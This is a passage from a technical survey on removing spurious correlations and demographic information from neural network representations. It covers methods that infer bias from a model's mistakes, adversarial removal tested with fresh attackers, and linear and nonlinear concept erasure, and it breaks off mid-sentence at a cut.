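Researchers who use a restricted model must still identify the bias when testing. Bahng and colleagues trained without bias labels, but to check whether training had worked, they needed digits with known colours, photographs grouped by texture and videos of mime artists.

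## Inferring the bias from the examples a model gets right or wrong

Unlike ReBias, some methods do not need anyone to specify where the bias can be found. They assume only that the bias is easier to learn than the task. A briefly trained network should then be right about the examples that follow the bias and wrong about those that conflict with it, so its mistakes point to the bias even if nobody has named it.

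### Why early mistakes are informative

Nam, Cha and colleagues tested this assumption in *Learning from Failure* (2020) by swapping the task and the bias. They trained networks on images of coloured digits, 99% of which showed the digit in its usual colour. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on unbiased test images, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on data with no link between colour and digit. But a network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, although colour and digit were linked just as strongly. Nam and colleagues call a bias "malignant" if it lowers accuracy on unbiased images and "benign" if it does not. They conclude that a bias is malignant only when it is easier to learn than the task.

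Training loss also behaved differently under malignant and benign biases. With a malignant bias, the loss on examples that follow the bias soon fell to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first, and began to fall only once the other loss was near zero. With a benign bias, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model of the data and an approximation of how networks train. The network learns the bias faster at the start if

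β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s is the strength of the bias feature and β_c is the strength of the genuine one. If α is the share of training examples in which the bias agrees with the label, then at 95% agreement the bias needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the genuine feature. At 60% agreement, it would need to be five times as strong.

### Two ways to learn from the mistakes

Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side, one meant to be biased and one meant to be used. For each batch of examples:

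1. The biased network takes a step to lower a generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the recorded label and q is a number between 0 and 1.
2. Each example gets a weight W = L_B/(L_B + L_D), where L_B and L_D are the ordinary cross-entropy losses of the biased network and the main network.
3. The main network takes a step to lower its own cross-entropy, with each example multiplied by W.

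The generalised loss multiplies the usual gradient by p^q, which gives more weight to examples the network already gets right. With q = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.93 at p = 0.9 and 0.20 at p = 0.1. Ordinary training pushes nine times as hard on an example at p = 0.1 as on one at p = 0.9, while the generalised loss pushes only about twice as hard. Training therefore does less to correct the biased network's early mistakes.

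Suppose the main network gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 for two pictures of frogs, one in a swamp and one against the sky. The biased network might give the right answer 0.95 for the frog in the swamp, which makes that picture's weight 0.13. It might give 0.05 for the frog against the sky, which makes that picture's weight 0.89. The main network therefore learns mostly from the frog against the sky.

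With 99.5% of the coloured digits following the bias, this raised unbiased accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which uses bias labels to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group, scored 59.7%.

Just Train Twice is simpler. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe two stages:

1. Train an ordinary network for a limited number of passes over the data (epochs) and list the training examples it gets wrong.
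2. Train a second network on the same data, with each listed example repeated λ times.

They compared the methods by accuracy on the worst group, meaning the worst combination of label and bias, in per cent:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO, with bias labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair, biased by gender) | 47.2 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
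| MultiNLI (sentence pairs, biased by negation) | 67.9 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments, biased by the groups they mention) | 57.4 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

Here Group DRO was better than both methods on every dataset. Just Train Twice also lowered average accuracy, most of all on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%. (Liu and colleagues tuned every method on a smaller set of examples that did have bias labels.)

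The mistakes that Liu and colleagues found on Waterbirds only partly support the early-learning assumption. The list of mistakes included 87.5% of the water birds on land, which made up 19.1% of the list but 1.2% of the training data. But the list also had a disproportionate number of water birds on water, which follow the bias. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network got these wrong because water birds were scarce overall. Removing the water birds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so some of the benefit came from correcting the shortage of water birds rather than from countering the bias.

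Knowing the bias can still help. *SelecMix* (2022), which blends training images to produce more examples that go against the bias, outperformed the methods it was compared with, except ReBias on coloured digits. The paper attributes the exception to ReBias's restricted network, which suits biases like colour.

### A thousand images, with and without wrong labels

Suppose a training set of frogs and birds has 1,000 images, of which 50 conflict with the bias. A briefly trained network that responds only to the background gets those 50 wrong and the other 950 right. If Just Train Twice repeats each mistake 19 times, the second network sees 950 conflicting images and 950 others per epoch. The background then no longer predicts the animal, so the network has to use something else. If each mistake were repeated 50 times (λ = 50), the conflicting images would outnumber the others by 2,500 to 950,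 and the network could do well by learning the reverse association between background and animal.

Now suppose some of the frogs in swamps have the label "bird" by mistake. The first network answers "frog", so these images join the list of mistakes. With λ = 19, the balance changes as follows:

| Wrong labels among the 1,000 images | Correctly labelled, follow the bias | Correctly labelled, conflict with it | Wrongly labelled | Wrong share after repetition |
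|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 × 19 = 950 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 930 | 50 × 19 = 950 | 20 × 19 = 380 | 17% |
| 100 | 850 | 50 × 19 = 950 | 100 × 19 = 1,900 | 51% |

In the last row, a network that recognises animals perfectly would match the recorded label 49% of the time. A network that always predicted the opposite of what the background suggests would match it 77% of the time, so training would favour the reversed bias.

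*Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) reports that both methods performed worse than ordinary training as the share of wrong labels grew. Cleaning the labels first did not solve the problem, because standard cleaning methods also treat hard examples as suspect and deleted valuable bias-conflicting images along with the mislabeled ones.

Ahn and Yun ignore the recorded label when choosing which examples to emphasise. They train a biased network and emphasise examples where its output has high entropy, meaning the network is uncertain. The network still confidently predicts "frog" for a mislabelled picture of a frog in a swamp, so that picture receives little emphasis. Their full method also limits the influence of wrong labels in the final training. It raised accuracy from 39.2% to 91.8% on coloured digits with 1% exceptions to the bias and 10% wrong labels.

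*Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) tested a more extreme case, in which each digit always had its own colour and 1% of the images had random labels, so the only images that seemed to break the pattern were mislabelled. One debiasing method reached its best accuracy at the start of training, before it had given those images much extra weight.

### An adversary that predicts a mark for "probably biased"

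Reweighting changes how much each example counts but does not directly remove anything from the representation. *MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) combines learning from mistakes with adversarial removal. Its adversary predicts a label that a program assigns during training, so nobody has to label the examples by race or gender.

*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) trains a detector to predict from the main model's representation whether the model will answer correctly, without giving the detector the right answer. Orgad and Belinkov argue that if the detector succeeds, the model is probably relying on a simple cue. BLIND then multiplies the example's loss by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the probability the detector gave to the actual outcome, meaning whether the model was right or wrong. With γ = 2, an example with s = 0.9 has its weight cut to 0.01, and one with s = 0.6 has its weight cut to 0.16.

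MABR uses the detectors differently:

1. For one epoch, the encoder and task head train as usual. A detector at each layer of the encoder learns to predict whether the final answer will be right. The detectors' gradients do not reach the encoder.
2. In later epochs, the program marks an example as biased if a detector's score exceeds a threshold or if the main model gets the example wrong.
3. At each layer, an adversary (which Yin and colleagues call a domain discriminator) learns to predict the mark from that layer's representation.
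4. Gradient reversal, summed over the layers, trains the encoder to make those predictions fail.

Yin and colleagues use several layers because they expect lower layers to contain associations between words, such as "nurse" with female pronouns, and higher layers to contain subtler stereotypes. They add the model's mistakes because the detectors mostly find easy examples. The mark therefore covers two different kinds of example, those with a predictable outcome and those the model gets wrong. Most examples get the mark, because Yin and colleagues set the threshold to leave only about 30% unmarked after the first epoch.

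They tested the method on two language tasks. One was to predict the sentiment of 100,000 tweets, where the bias was whether a tweet was in African American English or mainstream US English, as a stand-in for the writer's race. The other was to predict occupation from 400,000 online biographies, with gender as the bias. The "gap" below is the typical difference between two groups in how often the model correctly recognises a class (the root mean square over classes), so lower is better. These are the results with BERT, a pretrained text encoder:

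| Method | Given race or gender labels? | Sentiment accuracy | Race gap | Occupation accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 0.771 | 0.243 | 0.869 | 0.135 |
| INLP | Yes | 0.753 | 0.198 | 0.857 | 0.131 |
| R-LACE | Yes | 0.739 | 0.140 | 0.868 | 0.133 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 0.762 | 0.191 | 0.849 | 0.132 |
| BLIND | No | 0.759 | 0.202 | 0.826 | 0.136 |
| MABR | No | 0.766 | 0.137 | 0.857 | 0.101 |

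MABR had the smallest gap on both tasks and lost little accuracy. Its race gap was practically the same as R-LACE's, but R-LACE lost more accuracy. With a second encoder (RoBERTa in the tables but DeBERTa in the text), INLP had a smaller race gap than MABR, 0.088 against 0.126, but its accuracy fell to 0.647.

The comparison is less demanding than it looks, because INLP and R-LACE are applied after training and remove only the information that a linear classifier could use. Yin and colleagues did not compare MABR with an adversary trained on the real race or gender labels, which would have shown how much is lost by not using the labels.

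Orgad and Belinkov tested a version of BLIND whose detector predicts race or gender from supplied labels. With BERT, it cut the race gap from 0.267 to 0.124, while the version without labels only reached 0.240. For gender, the version with labels reached 0.122, worse than MABR's 0.101. The two papers' ordinary models differ a little, but the results suggest MABR can compete with at least one stronger method that uses labels.

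Both halves of the mark helped reduce the gaps. On occupation, leaving out the model's mistakes raised the gender gap from 0.101 to 0.119. Using one layer instead of all of them raised it to 0.128, close to the 0.135 of ordinary training. The same two changes made much less difference on sentiment, where the race gaps were 0.139 and 0.145. Yin and colleagues also trained their adversary to predict whether an example was on Just Train Twice's list of mistakes. This gave a race gap of 0.173, smaller than the 0.191 from repeating those examples but larger than the full method's.

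### What the adversary has removed

If the adversaries in MABR fail completely, the representation contains no information about the mark, but it may still contain information about race. For example, if the program marks 75% of the tweets in each dialect, the mark is independent of dialect, and an encoder could preserve the dialect perfectly while every adversary fails.

This possibility is realistic. Orgad and Belinkov checked whether their BLIND detectors reduced the weight of examples from one dialect or gender more than the other, and found that they did not. MABR's mark differs from BLIND's but comes from the same kind of detector.

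Orgad and Belinkov found some evidence in the other direction. They trained new classifiers to recover race and gender from BLIND's representations, and recovery generally became harder as γ increased, although some values were noisy. They call this surprising because BLIND never had those labels. In a control, giving the detector random labels had no significant effect on bias, so the reduction in bias was probably not just a side effect of disturbing the training. But BLIND reweights examples instead of using an adversary, so the result may not carry over to MABR.

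Yin and colleagues report no such test for race or gender. They do report that a measure of how much BERT's predictions depended on race fell from 0.039 to 0.003, but this is evidence about the predictions, not the representation.

It is also unclear how well the detectors identify bias. For BERT on the sentiment task, they were over 79% accurate before the adversarial stage and over 76% after it. The main model is right about 77% of the time on test tweets, so a detector that always predicted success would do about as well. Yin and colleagues, however, regard the detectors' accuracy as high and as support for the view that many of the examples contain shortcuts.

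Even a good detector could confuse easy examples with biased ones. Orgad and Belinkov rely on the argument that every simple correlation between a feature and the answer is misleading in complex language tasks. This claim seems too strong for sentiment classification, where the word "love" is a simple feature and also good evidence that a tweet is positive. They warn that a method like theirs may give developers false confidence, particularly because the remaining bias is harder to find without demographic labels.

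### Searching for groups that a classifier treats unequally

*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) introduces DebiAN, a method that starts from a definition of unfairness instead of an assumption about what is easy to learn. The paper defines a bias as any property that splits the images of one class into two groups with different rates of correct answers. Such a difference violates equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that concerns true positives.

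A second network, the discoverer, looks for such a split. It receives images that all have the same task label, such as women's faces, and gives each image a probability of belonging to group 1 or group 0. Its loss is

−log |P₁ − P₀|

where P₁ and P₀ are the classifier's average probabilities for the right answer in the two groups. Suppose the classifier gives four women probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.45 of being female. Putting the first two in one group and the last two in the other gives averages of 0.925 and 0.475, and a loss of 0.80. Pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives 0.725 and 0.675, and a loss of 3.0. The discoverer therefore learns whichever visible property best separates the women the classifier is sure about from the others.

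Putting everyone in one group would also give a low loss, without separating the true groups. The average for the empty group would count as zero, so the difference would be 0.70 and the loss only 0.36. To discourage this, Li and colleagues add a penalty for groups of unequal size, but they acknowledge that the penalty can make the true groups harder to find, since these are often unequal.

The two networks take turns training. After the discoverer updates its groups, the classifier trains with each image's loss multiplied by 1 plus the image's probability of being in the worse group, so no image's loss is weighted more than twice as heavily as another's.

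Li and colleagues tested what happens when there are two biases at once. They gave each digit a usual colour for the left half of its background, which appeared in 99% of training images, and another for the right half, which appeared in 95%. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both colours as usual | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
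| Only the left colour as usual | 97.1 | 4.7 | 95.6 |
| Only the right colour as usual | 27.5 | 98.6 | 76.5 |
| Neither colour as usual | 5.2 | 5.1 | 16.0 |
| Average | 57.4 | 52.0 | 72.0 |

Learning from Failure made the model rely on the right colour instead of the left. This happened because its biased network had learned only the stronger bias, and images without the usual left colour usually still had the usual right one. DebiAN did better on average, but its accuracy on images with neither usual colour was 16%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

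On CelebA, with gender as the bias, DebiAN raised worst-group accuracy in classifying blond hair from 37.9% to 52.9%. Learning from Failure reached 43.3%, compared with 77.2% in Liu and colleagues' test, which used bias labels for tuning.

The discoverer can also help people name a bias. Li and colleagues examined how it had split the images and which regions it had relied on, and found that a gender classifier was less confident about women when less of their hair was visible, even if the hair was long. A scene classifier did worse on bedrooms with twin beds and on outdoor restaurants. Few people would have thought to label these properties in advance. But a person still has to interpret the groups, and the method can find only two groups at a time or a continuous scale, so it does not cover biases with many classes.

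### Pseudo-labels in recent work

Another option is to guess the bias labels and then use a method that requires them. *Bias In, Bias Out?* does this with BISE, which removes neurons or filters from a trained network without changing the remaining weights. Each neuron or filter has a switch that determines whether it stays. Training sets the switches to lower both a task loss that gives bias-conflicting examples more weight and an estimate of how much an auxiliary classifier can learn about the bias from the representation.

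Most of the paper's experiments use true bias labels. When none are available, a second network trains for one epoch, and its prediction for each image serves as a pseudo-label. If it classifies an image as a frog, the image goes into the bias class associated with frogs. On CelebA, the pseudo-labels raised accuracy from 76.5% to 87.5%, compared with about 90% for true labels. The 87.5% is an average over the three best runs, so the usual gap between pseudo-labels and true labels may be larger.

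The bias term, which hides the bias, contributed little to BISE's accuracy and mainly made the network smaller. On coloured digits with true labels, pruning with neither the weights nor the bias term gave 91.9% accuracy. Adding the weights raised this to 96.0%, and adding the bias term as well gave 96.1%.

Pseudo-labels of this kind do not reveal what the bias is. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, try to tie them to recognisable properties. They train a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, together with an encoder that breaks each image down into separate "concepts". The procedure then has four steps:

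1. Train a linear classifier to predict the task label from the concepts.
2. Select the images in each class about which this classifier is most confident, and average their concepts.
3. Score each concept by how strongly its average pushes the classifier towards one answer or the other, and keep those that score highest in both classes.
4. Combine the selected concepts into a score for each image, and apply a threshold to get a pseudo-label.

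On CelebA, exchanging the selected concept between two images changed the apparent gender of the generated face and left most other details unchanged, so a person can check what the method has found. But the score is high for any concept that predicts the label well, including a genuine one. If hair colour had been easier to learn than gender, the method might have selected hair colour as the bias.

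Zhao and colleagues also compared the pseudo-labels with the recorded genders. In three of the four combinations of hair colour and gender, 80% to 99% of the training images had the right pseudo-label. In the fourth, which is blond men under the dataset's usual coding, only 50.3% did. Accurate labels matter most for blond men because they are the bias-conflicting group that ordinary classifiers get wrong most often.

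The pseudo-labels still worked well in training. With the rest of the method unchanged, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 68.5% with random labels, 88.7% with pseudo-labels and 89.8% with true labels. On Waterbirds, it was 75.3% with random labels, 83.3% with pseudo-labels and 90.4% with true labels, so the pseudo-labels gave only about half the improvement over random labels that true labels did. The full method reached 90.8% on Waterbirds by adding a second set of pseudo-labels from another algorithm.

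## Does a defeated adversary show that the bias is gone?

If gradient reversal works as intended, the adversary ends up predicting the bias variable no better than chance. This shows only that the encoder has defeated the one classifier it trained against. The representation may still contain the bias variable.

The adversary's loss puts a limit on what its failure can prove. Its average cross-entropy, L_adv, is never below the conditional entropy H(B|Z), so

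I(Z;B) ≥ H(B) − L_adv

With two equally common classes, H(B) is 0.693 nats. If an adversary reaches a loss of 0.60, the representation therefore contains at least 0.093 nats of information about the bias. An adversary that guesses has a loss of 0.693, which gives a lower bound of zero nats, and that bound holds for every representation.

The adversary also has a harder task than an attacker. The encoder changes at every training step to make the adversary's latest weights less useful, while an attacker can train on a frozen encoder for as long as needed.

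### An attacker with the adversary's own design

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much this matters for tweets. After deleting emojis and mentions of other users, they trained networks on two tasks: predicting whether a tweet had contained happy or sad emojis, and predicting whether it had mentioned another user. The bias variables were the tweet author's race, gender and age, each with two classes.

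An algorithm assigned the race labels, using the writer's location and wording to distinguish African American English from Standard American English. The labels are therefore closely tied to language, which makes race an extreme case. For gender and age, annotators checked the profiles of 436 users.

Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that knowing an author's race, gender or age did not help with the task, but the networks encoded these variables anyway. Without an adversary in training, an attacker could predict race from the sentiment network's representation 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network trained directly to predict race from the text reached 83.9%.

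They then added an adversary with gradient reversal. After 50 passes over the data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. But a new attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On a further 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%.

The other combinations gave similar results, with the adversary always ending near 50%:

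| Task | Bias variable | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage about race from the sentiment network, but less than a fifth of the leakage about gender.

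An accuracy of 56% is too high to be a fluke, since the standard error on 10,000 test tweets is only half a percentage point. It is also an average, and some authors were much more exposed than others. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment ten times and found 776 tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified correctly. If every tweet had the same 56% chance of being classified correctly each time, there would be about 270. The 776 tweets tended to use rarer words than tweets on which the attackers were evenly split, and some had unusual spellings, such as "Bestfrand". Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words appear too seldom in training for the adversary to remove what they reveal.

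Information about race survived even in the encoder's representations of the tweets it had trained on. Attackers trained on 90% of those tweets and tested on the other 10% still predicted race with between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy across the four combinations. Overfitting alone, with the encoder hiding race only in its training tweets, therefore doesn't explain the leak.

### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

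An obvious response is to strengthen the adversary. Elazar and Goldberg tried giving it more hidden units, increasing its weight λ, and training the encoder against several adversaries at once, each with different starting weights. They also repeated the race experiment on skewed data, in which most tweets with one sentiment came from one group and most of the rest came from the other. (The attacker still trained on balanced tweets, so it could not score well just by detecting sentiment.) These are some of the attackers' accuracies on race, in per cent:

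| Adversarial training | Balanced data | Skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| One adversary, 300 hidden units, λ = 1 | 56.0 | 60.6 |
| 8,000 hidden units | 57.1 | 68.7 |
| λ = 3 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| Two adversaries | 57.4 | 70.8 |
| Five adversaries | 54.8 | 58.6 |

Using five adversaries worked best on both versions of the data, but a larger or more heavily weighted adversary left more leakage than the standard one. For gender and age, larger and more heavily weighted adversaries often helped, though no setting was best in every case and none reduced the attacker's accuracy to 50%.

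Stronger adversaries also made training unstable. At λ = 5, the sentiment network never did better than guessing. With five adversaries, task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes over the data, and with ten, the network could not learn the task. Elazar and Goldberg also tried resetting the adversary's weights at intervals, starting its training early and adding layers, but none of these changes helped further.

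Adversarial training therefore reduced leakage in these experiments but did not eliminate it, and the adversary's own score did not show how much remained. Elazar and Goldberg recommend checking for leakage with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, defends the adversarial approach and blames the unstable training. As Edwards and Storkey had noticed, a weak adversary sends the encoder uninformative gradients and a strong one sends very small gradients. Knobbout's remedy, dampening, measures the adversary's advantage over guessing:

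d = (accuracy − g)/(1 − g), or 0 if this is negative

Here g is the share of the larger group in the batch. If g is 60% and the adversary is right 70% of the time, d is 0.25. When d is near 0, the adversary has little effect on the encoder, so it has time to learn. When d is near 1, the adversary hardly changes, so the encoder has time to adjust.

Knobbout combines this with an earlier idea, stacking, in which the developer freezes a trained encoder and trains another on its output. The new encoder cannot restore anything that the previous one discarded, so each round can reduce the information about the bias but not increase it.

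In one experiment, the variable to hide was whether a film review was positive or negative. A newly trained neural network identified the sentiment correctly 81% of the time from the uncensored representation and 69% of the time after ordinary adversarial training. After three stacked encoders with dampening, its accuracy was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The results also varied by about 3 points between runs instead of 12.

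A second experiment, on handwritten digits, was less successful. The aim was to hide which digits were 8s, and always answering "not an 8" would be right 90% of the time. The attacker scored 93% after stacking and 95% after ordinary adversarial training. With dampening but only one encoder, a logistic regression scored 91% while a neural network scored 98%, so the 8s would have seemed almost hidden if tested only with logistic regression.

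Knobbout's results address the complaint about instability fairly well, but Knobbout acknowledges that a stronger adversary than the one used in training might still recover some of the bias.

### Minimising an upper bound

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, argue that the adversary is unnecessary. They start from the same goal of reducing I(Z;B), but expand it differently. The encoder computes Z from the input X alone, so Z says nothing about the bias beyond what X already does. This gives

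I(Z;B) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|B)

Writing the last term as H(X|B) − H(X|Z,B) turns the equation into

I(Z;B) = I(Z;X) + H(X|Z,B) − H(X|B)

The final term depends only on the data, which leaves two quantities to minimise. I(Z;X) is the information that the representation holds about the input. H(X|Z,B) is the uncertainty about the input that remains when both the representation and the bias label are known. Moyer and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by training a decoder to reconstruct the input from Z and the bias label.

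Suppose the decoder has to rebuild a picture of a frog and already has the label "swamp". Recording the swamp in Z too would not help the decoder, but it would increase I(Z;X). The encoder therefore does best to keep the frog and leave out whatever the label already supplies.

The method minimises an upper bound on the leakage, because a poor decoder makes the estimate too high. Adversarial training relies on a lower bound, because a poor adversary makes the estimate too low. But nobody knows H(X|B) for photographs or census records, so a developer can't tell from the final loss how many bits of leakage remain and still needs an attacker to find out.

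Moyer and colleagues trained such attackers on the Adult census data, where the bias variable was gender and always guessing the larger group would be right 67.5% of the time. (Xie and colleagues name age as the variable, but Moyer and colleagues point out that the data preparation they cite specifies gender.)

| Method | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on the income task |
|---|---|---|
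| Xie and colleagues' adversarial method | 88.8 | 83.1 |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 88.2 | 84.2 |
| Moyer and colleagues' method | 77.6 | 84.2 |

The adversary trained with the encoder could not predict gender well, but a new one easily could. Xie and colleagues reported almost no leakage. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce that figure, although they followed the published design as closely as they could. They acknowledge that they may have accidentally built a stronger attacker. On the much smaller German credit dataset, the attacker scored 81.1% against the adversarial method and 69.8% against Moyer and colleagues' own method. Always guessing the larger group would score 72.5%.

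Their own method still left the attacker about ten points above guessing on the Adult dataset. They also acknowledge that a perfect adversary would lead to the same solution as their bound. The case against adversaries is therefore practical, because real adversaries fall short of the best possible classifier and give the encoder a misleading signal.

### Erasing a direction

A different approach leaves the encoder alone and edits its output. *Null It Out* (2020), a later paper by Elazar, Goldberg, Shauli Ravfogel and others, introduces one such method, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP finds the direction in the representation that a linear classifier uses to predict the bias, then deletes that direction.

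For example, suppose the representation has two numbers, x and y, and there are four people:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Group 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Group 1 | 2 | 3 |

A linear classifier can separate the groups with a cut-off at x = 1. Projection sets x to 0 for everyone, which leaves only y. The average of y is 0 in both groups, so logistic regression can do no better than give each group a probability of 50%.

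One projection is often not enough. If the groups' averages also differed in y, and the first classifier relied on x alone, deleting x would leave the difference in y for another classifier to use. INLP therefore trains a new linear classifier after each projection and deletes its direction too, until linear classifiers fail. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes deleting the direction that joins the two groups' averages instead. In its experiments on gender in word vectors, a single such projection protected about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed other relationships between words less.

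*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with a formula:

1. Rescale the representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Delete the part that is correlated with the bias label.
3. Undo the rescaling.

For a bias with two classes, this deletes at most one direction. In the example, it would set x to its average of 1 for everyone and leave y unchanged. Of all linear edits that achieve the same protection, it makes the smallest average squared change to the representation. A developer fits the formula on labelled examples and can then apply it to examples without labels.

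The guarantee is that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average cross-entropy than one that ignores the representation. This holds exactly on the data used for fitting, which adversarial training does not guarantee, but it covers only linear classifiers. In the example, an attacker that squares y gets 1 for everyone in group 0 and 9 for everyone in group 1, so it classifies all four people correctly. Neural networks with a hidden layer can easily learn such functions.

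Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee concerns average loss, not accuracy. A cut-off at y = 2 classifies three of the four people correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUC, noting that a linear score can still rank one group above the other once the averages are equal.

Linear erasure is therefore a reasonable choice when a developer controls how the representation will be processed next and knows that the processing will be linear. It offers much less protection if someone else can attach a larger network.

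### Two attempts at nonlinear erasure in 2026

Two methods from 2026 aim to make the representation fully independent of the recorded bias label. Both measure the dependence between representation and label with HSIC, which ReBias applies instead to the outputs of two networks.

HSIC measures how strongly smooth functions of the representation vary with the label. In the four-person example, y² is a smooth function that varies with the label, so HSIC would still be above zero after the projection. As in ReBias, a true value of zero means independence, so no attacker can succeed. A program can also estimate HSIC directly from a batch, without an adversary that might fall behind.

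Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use it to edit the output of pretrained language models in repeated rounds:

1. Train a small encoder to lower HSIC between its output and the bias label, while keeping HSIC with the original representation high. If task labels are available, the encoder also keeps HSIC with them high.
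2. Among functions of this output that do not vary with the bias label, find those that best preserve the information to be kept.
3. Use these functions as the input to a new encoder, and repeat.

They tested the method, Obliviator, on race in tweets and gender in online biographies. Against each method they trained ten attackers, three neural networks and seven support vector machines (SVMs), and reported the highest accuracy. With the best of the earlier methods, which included INLP and an adversarial one, the best attacker was still 8 to 14 points more accurate than always guessing the larger group. With Obliviator, it was almost no more accurate than that guess.

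Even a fresh attacker's failure can easily mislead. In a side experiment, Akbari and colleagues trained a single large encoder without the repeated rounds. Neural network attackers could only guess, while an SVM was right about 80% of the time. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions in the representation, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM, which shows that the networks had earlier failed to learn to use information that was present.

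Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical guarantee of optimal erasure. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, offer a guarantee under idealised conditions. Their method has an encoder that turns the language model's output X into a new representation Z, and a decoder, d, that rebuilds X from Z and the bias label. The loss has two terms:

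‖X − d(Z,B)‖² + λ HSIC(Z,B)

As in Moyer and colleagues' method, the decoder receives the label, so the encoder can drop the bias without making reconstruction harder. HSIC then penalises any remaining dependence between the representation and the label.

The theorem assumes that X is made up of the bias variable B and everything else, U, that each combination of the two gives a different X, and that U is independent of B. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and Z is independent of B, then

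I(X;Z) = H(U)

In other words, Z keeps everything except the bias, and no other representation that is independent of the bias could keep more.

The theorem assumes that Z and B are independent, so it is more informative about what the method preserves than about what it removes. It does not show that training will achieve this independence, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge as much. Experiments are still needed to test whether the bias is gone in practice.

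They tested representations from BERT with three types of attacker. One was a neural network, one was an SVM, and one copied the labels of the most similar examples (nearest neighbours). These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Data and bias variable | Always guessing the larger group | Neural network | SVM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 53.7 | 55.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 |
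| Tweets labelled for mentions, race | 50.1 | 52.9 | 56.0 | 57.3 |
| Tweets labelled for sentiment, race | 63.1 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 62.4 |

The erasure is strong, given that a classifier could identify gender from the original biographies more than 99% of the time. But the best attacker varies between datasets, and on the mention data leakage was highest with the simplest of the three, at 57.3%. That is lower than the 63.1% that Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018 for the same task and bias variable, although they used a different encoder and sample of tweets.

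Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without an attacker. They calculated HSIC on held-out examples, then shuffled the bias labels 500 times to see what values chance would produce. If the true value is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence. They ran it on 20 separate samples of each size, so about one rejection in 20 would be expected by chance:

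| Data | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled for mentions | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Tweets labelled for sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

For the original BERT representations, the test rejected independence every time. After erasure, the remaining dependence was too weak to detect with 1,000 examples but often detectable with 5,000. So these representations are not independent of race, even though some attackers barely beat guessing. (In their main comparisons, Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs, judged by task accuracy minus leakage, so a typical run may do somewhat worse.)

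Better erasure methods still require naming the bias. INLP trains its classifiers on bias labels, LEACE calculates correlations with those labels, Moyer and colleagues give them to the decoder, and the two methods from 2026 use them to calculate HSIC. Most of these methods need the labels only for fitting, which helps with privacy and cost once a system is in use. But Akbari and colleagues list the need for precise definitions as a limitation, because such definitions may be unavailable or differ between cultures. They suggest that existing AI models could supply missing labels but did not test how much errors in those labels would matter.

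### A test that could settle the matter

Researchers still use gradient reversal without testing the finished representation. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, for example, trained gender classifiers on the original and scrubbed CVs, but they don't report training a new attacker on the representation that adversarial training produced. Instead, they compared the distributions of men's and women's predicted scores. For the full biographies, these became more similar with all nine language models. With RoBERTa, the divergence fell from 0.178 to 0.034.

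This is good evidence that the scores depend less on gender, and an employer who uses only the scores may not need further evidence. It does not show that gender is missing from the representation, because a new head could still predict gender from it.

A convincing test of removal would take place after training and include the following:

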